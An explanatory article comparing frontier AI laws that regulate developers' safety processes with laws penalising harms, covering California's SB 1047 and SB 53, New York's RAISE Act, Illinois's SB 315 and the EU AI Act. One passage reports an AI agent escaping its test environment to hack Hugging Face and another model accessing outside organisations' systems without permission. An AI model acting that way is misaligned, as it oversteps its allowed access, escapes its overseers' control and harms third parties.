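# Should frontier AI law regulate developers' safety processes or penalise specified harms?

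## What is the difference between regulating a safety process and penalising a harm?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies train them. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have tried to write laws against the worst harms these models might cause or help people cause, such as building a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. American bills typically define such catastrophic harm by a number of casualties or an amount of damage. A legislature can address it with two kinds of rule. A process-based rule requires the developer to take specified steps to manage the risk, and the state can enforce it whether or not harm occurs. An outcome-based rule attaches a ban, a penalty or a duty to pay to a specified harm, and lets the developer decide how to avoid it.

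The choice has been a recurring issue in American AI politics since 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and in 2026 the debate moved to federal proposals. There are at least five options, some of them hard to place on either side, although people on both sides tend to talk as if there were only two.

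### Five designs and one cyberattack

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains models above the size or capability threshold in a given law) sells access to a new model. An outsider uses prompts to get around the model's safeguards, then uses it to find and exploit a flaw in widely used business software, causing $2 billion of damage. Nobody at the company wanted this. The design of the law determines what the company had to do beforehand, when anyone could take it to court, and what they would have to prove.

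Under detailed technical mandates, the statute itself lists the precautions. The developer might have to run a named hacking test before release, encrypt the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to a stated standard, and block listed types of request. The state can act as soon as the developer skips an item, even if the model is never released, and it only has to prove the omission. But a developer that completed the whole list has broken no rule, even if the $2 billion is still lost. Rules this specific are easy to check, but they go out of date, because a hacking test from 2026 may reveal little about a model from 2028.

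A management-based rule requires a company to write and follow its own safety plan without dictating what the plan says. The term comes from Coglianese and Lazer (2003). *Management-Based Regulation* contrasts these rules with technology-based rules, which prescribe methods, and performance-based rules, which prescribe results. Its case studies come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), a working paper of the same name, described the effect as a shift of discretion from the regulator to the company.

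In AI law the plan is usually called a safety framework. Suppose a developer's framework promised an outside hacking test before every release, and the developer skipped the test to meet a launch date. The state could sue that week, long before the attack, using the framework and the release records as evidence. It would not have to show that the test would have prevented anything. The case is harder if the developer faithfully follows a weak plan, because whether it has done anything wrong then depends on whether the law sets a minimum standard for the plan itself. Coglianese and Lazer cite ambiguity over what counts as "good management" as one reason this design is complicated to run.

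Disclosure duties require a developer to tell the public or the state what it does, without requiring it to do more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the final texts of SB 53 and RAISE leave outside audits optional and only require developers to say whether they used one. In the cyberattack case, the company would have had to publish its safety framework beforehand and report the incident afterwards, within 15 days under SB 53, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The state could act on a missing, late or false statement, and would prove its case by comparing the statement with the facts. Under a pure disclosure law, a developer that truthfully announced "we do not test for hacking ability" would comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto,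 treats transparency as most valuable when it is purposeful, actionable and focused on outcomes. It also acknowledges that companies may challenge compulsory disclosure on free speech grounds under the First Amendment.

A ban can target either a harm or the intention to cause one. A statute targeting harm might fine any developer whose model materially contributes to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. The developer would choose its own precautions, and the state would act only after the damage occurred, when it would have to prove the size of the damage and the model's part in it. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), in force since 1 January 2026, instead targets intention. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.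 A developer can break this rule without anyone being hurt, because the violation depends on intention rather than damage.

HB 149 would almost certainly not reach the developer in the $2 billion case. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, which gives victims no right to sue. The attorney general would have to prove that the company aimed at crime, and it did not. A separate clause shields a defendant when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way, as happened here. Even if the developer were liable, the penalty for a violation that a court finds uncurable would be $80,000 to $200,000, at most one ten-thousandth of the damage. A continuing violation could add up to $40,000 a day. The attorney general must also give written notice and wait 60 days before suing, and the developer can end the matter in that time by curing the violation.

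Liability after harm does not dictate the developer's methods but lets victims claim compensation for their losses. Under negligence, they must prove that the developer owed them reasonable care (the precautions a sensible actor would take), that it fell short, that the shortfall caused their loss, and how much they lost. The cyberattack makes several of these steps difficult. The developer will argue that a criminal did the damage, and the court will ask whether the developer should have foreseen such a criminal. The developer will also argue that the attacker could have used another model. Much of the $2 billion may be purely financial loss, and American courts are often reluctant to award compensation for that in negligence.

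Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, however careful the defendant was. Victims do not have to prove that the defendant was careless, but they still have to prove that the model caused their loss. American courts apply strict liability in a few settings, such as blasting with explosives and some defective products, so a legislature that wanted it for frontier AI would probably have to pass a statute.

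### Where the two poles blur

Negligence law, like a purely outcome-based rule, applies only after somebody suffers a loss, but the trial is mostly about process. To decide whether the developer took reasonable care, the court would read its safety framework, test results and internal messages about the launch date, and compare its conduct with that of other developers. A regulator would demand nearly the same documents under a management-based rule, but some years earlier. A developer that takes the threat of a lawsuit seriously will therefore start writing them now.

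A rule can also have the opposite mixture, governing conduct but requiring a court to estimate outcomes to establish a breach. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling catastrophic harm. The state could have taken legal action before any harm happened, but a developer could not have complied by completing a list of steps. A court would have had to estimate how likely a disaster was, how bad it would have been, and whether the precautions had reduced the risk enough.

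People often confuse when a court can step in with what it examines once it does. A court hears a negligence claim after the harm but examines the developer's conduct, whereas it can enforce a ban on unreasonable risk before any harm by examining a possible outcome. Of the five designs, only technical mandates seem to be purely a way of regulating process, and only strict liability purely a way of penalising harm.

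Even the Texas act, which its enforcement clauses keep very narrow, includes several provisions about process. A developer escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The act also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, which is odd in a statute whose bans depend mainly on intent. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics, its known limitations and a description of its safeguards. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, expected many private companies to face regulatory review as a result, although the law forbids only a few intentional harms.

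### The European Union's rules for the largest models

The fullest process-based regime in force is European. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the European term for frontier models. Their providers have four duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
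- to assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, without undue delay;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against attack.

The article is short and leaves almost everything open. The longer Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms it as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not among the signatories.

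*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a loop that each signatory must complete before it puts a model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, writes scenarios for them, and analyses each risk through tests, modelling and outside information. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria and risk tiers defined and justified in its own framework. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its confirmation, and the signatory must reassess the framework at least once a year. Most of this is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. The requirement that risks be "acceptable" is the exception, because a signatory can complete every step and still reach a result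 that the Commission disputes.

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists "cyber offence" among the risks that providers must address, so the developer in the $2 billion case would have had to address hacking. The Commission could have acted as soon as the company failed to assess or reduce that risk, without having to prove that the failure caused the attack. After the attack, the Code would give the company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 55 itself gives the victims no claim to compensation.

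These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

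Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of the largest models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to press reports summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). During the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had accessed the systems of three other organisations without permission. Both companies had volunteered some paperwork before the formal requests, but the AI Office found it insufficient.

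It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption excludes testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model does leave out models in research and development before release. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from "the development" of a model. The dispute matters beyond this Act because process-based laws are meant to catch trouble early, and in these two cases the trouble came during testing.

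Americans have used the European rules both as a template and as a warning. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, drew primarily on the Code's safety chapter for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), and researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, wrote that the Code may indicate the norms that shape global expectations. When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But CSIS found that SB 1047 went much further than the EU Act on this class of model, with a shutdown requirement and duties for computing providers that European legislators never considered.

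### Two questions to keep apart

Who a law covers is separate from what it requires. Many frontier laws use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. American bills often set it at 10^26 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that compute is an appealing measure because capability tends to rise with it and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Some laws add a revenue threshold, such as $500 million a year. Use-based regulation instead covers what people do with AI, whatever the size of the model. Any of these criteria can be combined with any of the five designs. HB 149, for example, has no compute threshold.

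The remaining question is which government decides. In the United States, this is usually a question of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress could preempt state law with a process-based rule, an outcome-based rule, or no rule of its own.

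## What did California, New York and Illinois put into law?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law since September 2025, ahead of Congress. The three laws share most of their wording, and all grew out of the debate over the vetoed SB 1047.

### SB 1047: safety duties joined to penalties for harm

State senator Scott Wiener's bill passed both houses in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, plus expensive modifications of such models. Before training began, a developer would already have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut down training and every copy of the model under its control, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework.

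Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. "Critical harm", the bill's term for catastrophic harm, included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

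The protocol's protections had to be good enough that, if they worked, the developer would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm. A developer therefore could not have complied by faithfully following a weak plan. A court assessing reasonable care would have considered the protocol's quality, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols for similarly powerful models.

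The penalty clause makes the bill a hybrid of process regulation and harm-based penalties. The attorney general could have sought these penalties only if a developer had broken one of the bill's rules and the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Because the state had to prove a violation, this was not strict liability. The harm did not have to be catastrophic, and one injury would have been enough. The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million. The attorney general could also have claimed damages, including punitive damages.

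Wiener added the harm condition late, in mid-August 2024, when he restricted the bill's penalties and removed the Frontier Model Division. The AI company Anthropic had asked for both changes in a letter a few weeks earlier. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, presented the new limit on penalties as an answer to worries about "premature enforcement". The division was to be a new state entity overseeing the development of frontier models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 version. Its main jobs, such as updating the compute threshold and issuing safety guidance, went to an existing agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Wiener also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of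 safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care.

These amendments narrowed enforcement before any harm occurred but did not end it. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, although, as Calvin noted, California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A cloud company that set up no identity checks for customers training frontier-scale models would have risked a $50,000 penalty even if no harm resulted, but a developer that ignored its own safety protocol would have risked no civil penalty for that until somebody got hurt or the danger became imminent.

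### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected chiefly that it sorted models by cost and computation. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

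The complaint about small models is a reason to cover more developers, but the complaint about basic functions is a reason to cover fewer. Use-based regulation could address both, and Newsom pointed out that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks". It is less clear how such regulation would deal with the harms SB 1047 targeted, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask in an ordinary chat window, which nobody would classify beforehand as a high-risk environment.

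On its face, the message is an objection to the bill's scope and the evidence behind it, not to process-based rules as such. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He did not specifically criticise the audits, the shutdown requirement or the penalties. He wanted any rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and to keep pace with the technology.

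That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, given the law he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a test of company size, and takes no more account of where a model is deployed. Its threshold is also slower to update, because a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency change the threshold by regulation every year. The two bills differed most in the weight of the duties and the consequences of breaking them, which he hardly discussed in his veto message.

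### The California Report

Newsom turned to a working group for the evidence he wanted. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies go on managing their own risks and outsiders get enough information to check.

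Much of their argument came from history. Tobacco companies knew from internal research that smoking was dangerous but disputed it in public for decades. Fossil fuel companies had good climate forecasts from their own scientists but cast doubt on the same conclusions. The early designers of the internet gave security little priority, and it was difficult to add later because so much already depended on their choices. The group also argued that a government can act on a harm before seeing it, since people could predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

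Tobacco and oil are good arguments for disclosure, but they fit AI imperfectly. Those companies had the crucial knowledge and hid it, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do, and a duty to publish does not by itself create the missing knowledge. That is a reason to have outsiders test the models too, and the group recommended legal protection for independent researchers who do so in good faith. It also advised governments to:

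- require more disclosure about safety practices, security and testing before release;
- set up a system for reporting incidents, so that officials learn about harm after release;
- consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no law;
- combine compute thresholds with other measures.

The legislative findings in SB 53 repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word. The one omission is third-party evaluations, which the report listed alongside whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency.

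### SB 53

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the capability levels it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally.

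The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must send summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state, by default every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty clause, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), allows up to $1 million per violation for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the clause covers. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty clause does not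 cover them.

Liability for harm was the biggest part of SB 1047 that Wiener gave up. No penalty in SB 53 depends on anyone being hurt, and the attorney general cannot claim damages under it. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended one social media message about the new text with "No liability." But SB 53 leaves other law in place, so victims could still sue for negligence. SB 53 also omits the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits, the duties for cloud companies and the Board of Frontier Models.

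The enacted law also left out the ban on unreasonable risk and the minimum standard for the plan. The legislature's findings mention "due care", but the operative sections never require it. A developer could set its danger thresholds very high and still comply if it published and followed them. It could also weaken its framework later if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

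In one respect, though, SB 53 allows more enforcement before harm occurs than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework even when nobody has been hurt and no danger is imminent, which SB 1047 no longer allowed after August 2024. SB 53 is therefore closer to a purely process-based rule than SB 1047 was. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a similar shift from liability towards transparency in bills from New York and Michigan.

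California's definition of catastrophic risk also has limits beyond its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The hypothetical $2 billion attack would probably qualify if the outsider gave the model a target and left it to work, but not if he directed each step, in which case the developer might have nothing to report. SB 1047 would have covered a model that merely gave "precise instructions" for an attack, but only if the target was critical infrastructure. New York and Illinois later copied California's definition.

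### New York's two versions of RAISE

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required a company that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models to write a safety protocol, implement "appropriate safeguards" and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred the company from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except for development and testing.

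The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a $100 million model. But New York did not make them conditional on harm. The attorney general could have asked a court to block a release, or to penalise one that had already happened, because the risk was unreasonable. None of the other texts both banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk and allowed penalties this large before any harm or imminent danger.

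Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. Her signature was conditional on an agreement to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The complaint has some force against the act's ban on "unreasonable risk", which gives a developer no test or number to aim for. The legislature dropped the ban rather than making it more specific.

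Hochul signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It repealed the original article and substituted a text based on SB 53. It also removed the duty to implement safeguards and the power to seek injunctions, and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The safety frameworks that California and New York require are nearly identical, although only in New York must developers describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks identical.

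New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. Its law also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers. These developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements, so the act may become more demanding. However, these powers probably do not allow it to restore the ban.

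CSIS also found that, among the state bills it compared, the most demanding versions failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The California and New York legislatures acknowledged in their findings that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks.

### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar except for the Illinois audits. The Illinois General Assembly did not adopt a rival bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which offered developers a safe harbor from liability.

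| Law | Whom it covers | Duties before harm | Consequences after harm | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Protocol, safeguards, shutdown capability, audit; no release at unreasonable risk | Penalties and damages if a violation caused the harm; report within 72 hours | Outside auditor, attorney general | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
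| SB 53 (California, in force 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; transparency reports; no false statements | Report within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE as passed (New York, June 2025) | Developers of frontier models with over $100 million in total training compute costs | Protocol, safeguards; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Report within 72 hours | Attorney general, homeland security division | $10 million, then $30 million |
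| RAISE as amended (New York, in force January 2027) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus an ownership filing | Report within 72 hours | New oversight office, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois, framework and audits from January 2028) | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus an ownership filing and annual audit | Report within 72 hours | Outside auditor, emergency management agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

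The Illinois audit addresses a weakness in the other two laws. To learn whether a developer followed its own framework, California and New York depend largely on the developer's statements, employees who come forward, and incidents that reveal a failure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

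Under the Illinois act, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, disclosure and truthful statements. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe enough, so a developer can receive a clean report by carefully following a weak plan. SB 1047's auditors would have had to consider safety as well, because the provisions they checked included the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonable risk. The Illinois act also has no equivalent of SB 1047's binding state regulations for auditors. It relies instead on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although few exist in this field.

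A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that violates its framework. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal incident-reporting law instead of its own act only if the federal law also requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

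## Who has opposed duties before harm, and what do they want instead?

Many opponents of SB 1047 accepted that frontier AI needed some law, but wanted the state to wait for harm before acting, regulate users, or leave the matter to Congress. Several have since changed their minds, so the dates of their statements matter. A company that SB 1047 would have covered made the clearest case for an outcome-based rule.

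### Anthropic's deterrence proposal

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support SB 1047 if Wiener rebuilt it around deterrence. It objected to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning legal action by the state against a developer before any harm has happened. Its alternative had three parts:

- A company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not set the plan's content.
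- Before any harm, the state would enforce only honesty, by acting against companies that published no plan or misrepresented whether they followed it.
- If a catastrophe occurred and a defective plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

The detailed amendments would also have let the state act against a developer that failed to implement its own plan or whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

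Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, and applying it to a first product launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". A new state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily choose the wrong precautions and make them compulsory. If developers instead faced liability for harm, they could change their methods as they learned. A company that thought catastrophic risk was imaginary could skip the precautions, but it would be liable if harm followed.

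Anthropic also explained why a developer should be liable for a criminal's act. A laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, so courts rightly do not hold it liable. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and Anthropic thought this created a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

The liability test is weak because it depends on standards that Anthropic said were missing. A court would have had to compare the plan with "best practices or relevant standards", which Anthropic expected to emerge as companies experimented. If a catastrophe happened before they had emerged, the court would have little to judge the plan by except the catastrophe itself.

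Wiener accepted many of the amendments, and on 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about the audits and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions. It also warned that under transparency rules alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It added that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, once best practices were better established.

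A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, praising its disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. SB 53 has the published plan and the honesty rule from the 2024 proposal, but not the shared liability, which Anthropic had called the core of the proposal. In its endorsement, Anthropic did not ask for shared liability to be restored, but asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to have power to update the rules.

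By June 2026 Anthropic wanted much more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the shape of the risks was unclear, but that "now the risks are clearly here". His main example was the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

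A proposal from Anthropic (2026) would require large developers to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They would also have to bring in an outside evaluator within six months of enactment. Anthropic offered several ways for the government to block or deter a release. Under one option, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and would have to go to court for a remedy. Complying would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

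This came less than two years after the August 2024 letter, roughly on the schedule Anthropic had predicted. But in 2024 Anthropic had set the condition that best practices should be better established, and in 2026 it conceded that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Anthropic seems to have changed its estimate of the danger more than its confidence in the remedies.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The proposed size test partly addresses that charge, because the rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million of annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion of annual research spending. A start-up would still face the full cost of compliance when it began to compete with the leaders.

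### Cost and vagueness

In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups Chamber of Progress, TechNet and CCIA opposed SB 1047. Opponents commonly complained that compliance would be expensive and that no developer could be sure it had complied. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made this case carefully in a letter dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later cited her letter in its own letter to Newsom.

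Lofgren wrote that the bill required developers to follow guidance that did not yet exist, and that no standardised test could reliably show whether a model could cause a "critical harm". She also thought it focused on hypothetical disasters at the expense of discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, which were already hurting people.

The best reply to the objection about cost came from Anthropic, which told Newsom that the amended bill was probably a feasible burden "for companies like ours" and largely exempted smaller ones. That is good evidence about rich developers, but not about others. Wiener said he was only asking the companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly promised.

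Vagueness is a harder problem. Precise tests would have given developers certainty, but if the science was as immature as Lofgren believed, they would probably have been the wrong tests. Waiting for harm does not make the standard clearer, because a court hearing a negligence claim must also decide what reasonable care required, though fewer companies ever have to answer that question.

Another part of Lofgren's case is weaker now than it was in 2024, when she could fairly write that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or helping to make weapons. OpenAI quoted her letter approvingly that year, but by June 2026 it was warning that models had begun to show abilities that raised concerns about cyber offence and biological misuse.

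### Regulating use instead of development

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected to regulating models at all. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, a legislature should regulate the bomb rather than the motor, because the motor's maker cannot foresee every use and should not be held responsible for all of them.

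Anthropic's point about the laptop also applies to the motor, which cannot refuse to be used in a bomb. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face is another problem for use-based law, because there was no customer and no harmful application to regulate. Such a law could treat the developer as the user of its own model, but it would then regulate development.

People who prefer use-based rules also tend to dislike compute thresholds, which they think measure a model's size but are a poor guide to the danger of any particular use. Even supporters of thresholds have doubts. In 2025 Anthropic called SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations an "acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In 2026 it proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, the same as the European figure, and suggested adding a capability threshold later because dangerous models may become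 cheaper to train.

Lowering the threshold would cover models that are small but dangerous. It would not answer Ng's objection, because it would also cover additional general-purpose models whose uses are mostly harmless. Both sides have used thresholds when doing so served their aims, and Illinois's SB 3444 used one to decide which developers would be protected from lawsuits.

### Models that developers cannot recall

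Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them. Fei-Fei Li, who went on to co-lead Newsom's working group, argued in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt this practice and the academic research that depends on it, and other academics agreed. Lofgren said that if the original developer is liable when a stranger misuses its model, "the natural response" is to stop releasing open models. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

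The final text of Wiener's bill largely resolved the worry about switching models off, because the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. The worry about liability is more serious, and it applies at least as strongly to outcome-based rules. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, but one that has published the weights can do neither. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would still have exposed both to shared liability for a catastrophe. A developer of open models might well prefer a duty to publish a safety framework, which it can meet before release, to an open-ended duty to pay damages.

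Some process-based rules fail for open models too. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology of OpenAI's federal proposal, Khan (2026) observed that a developer cannot report incidents it cannot see, so a reporting duty in effect exempts open models. If nobody can recall or monitor a model after release, checks are useful only before release. This lack of control therefore supports both lighter liability for open developers and stricter testing of their most capable models.

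### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on 21 August, the same day Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having. OpenAI supported the aim of safe development but argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters for federal agencies, and that state rules might drive companies out of California. Senator Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to the role of the state's agencies but said almost nothing about what developers would have to do.

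Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both or was about to.

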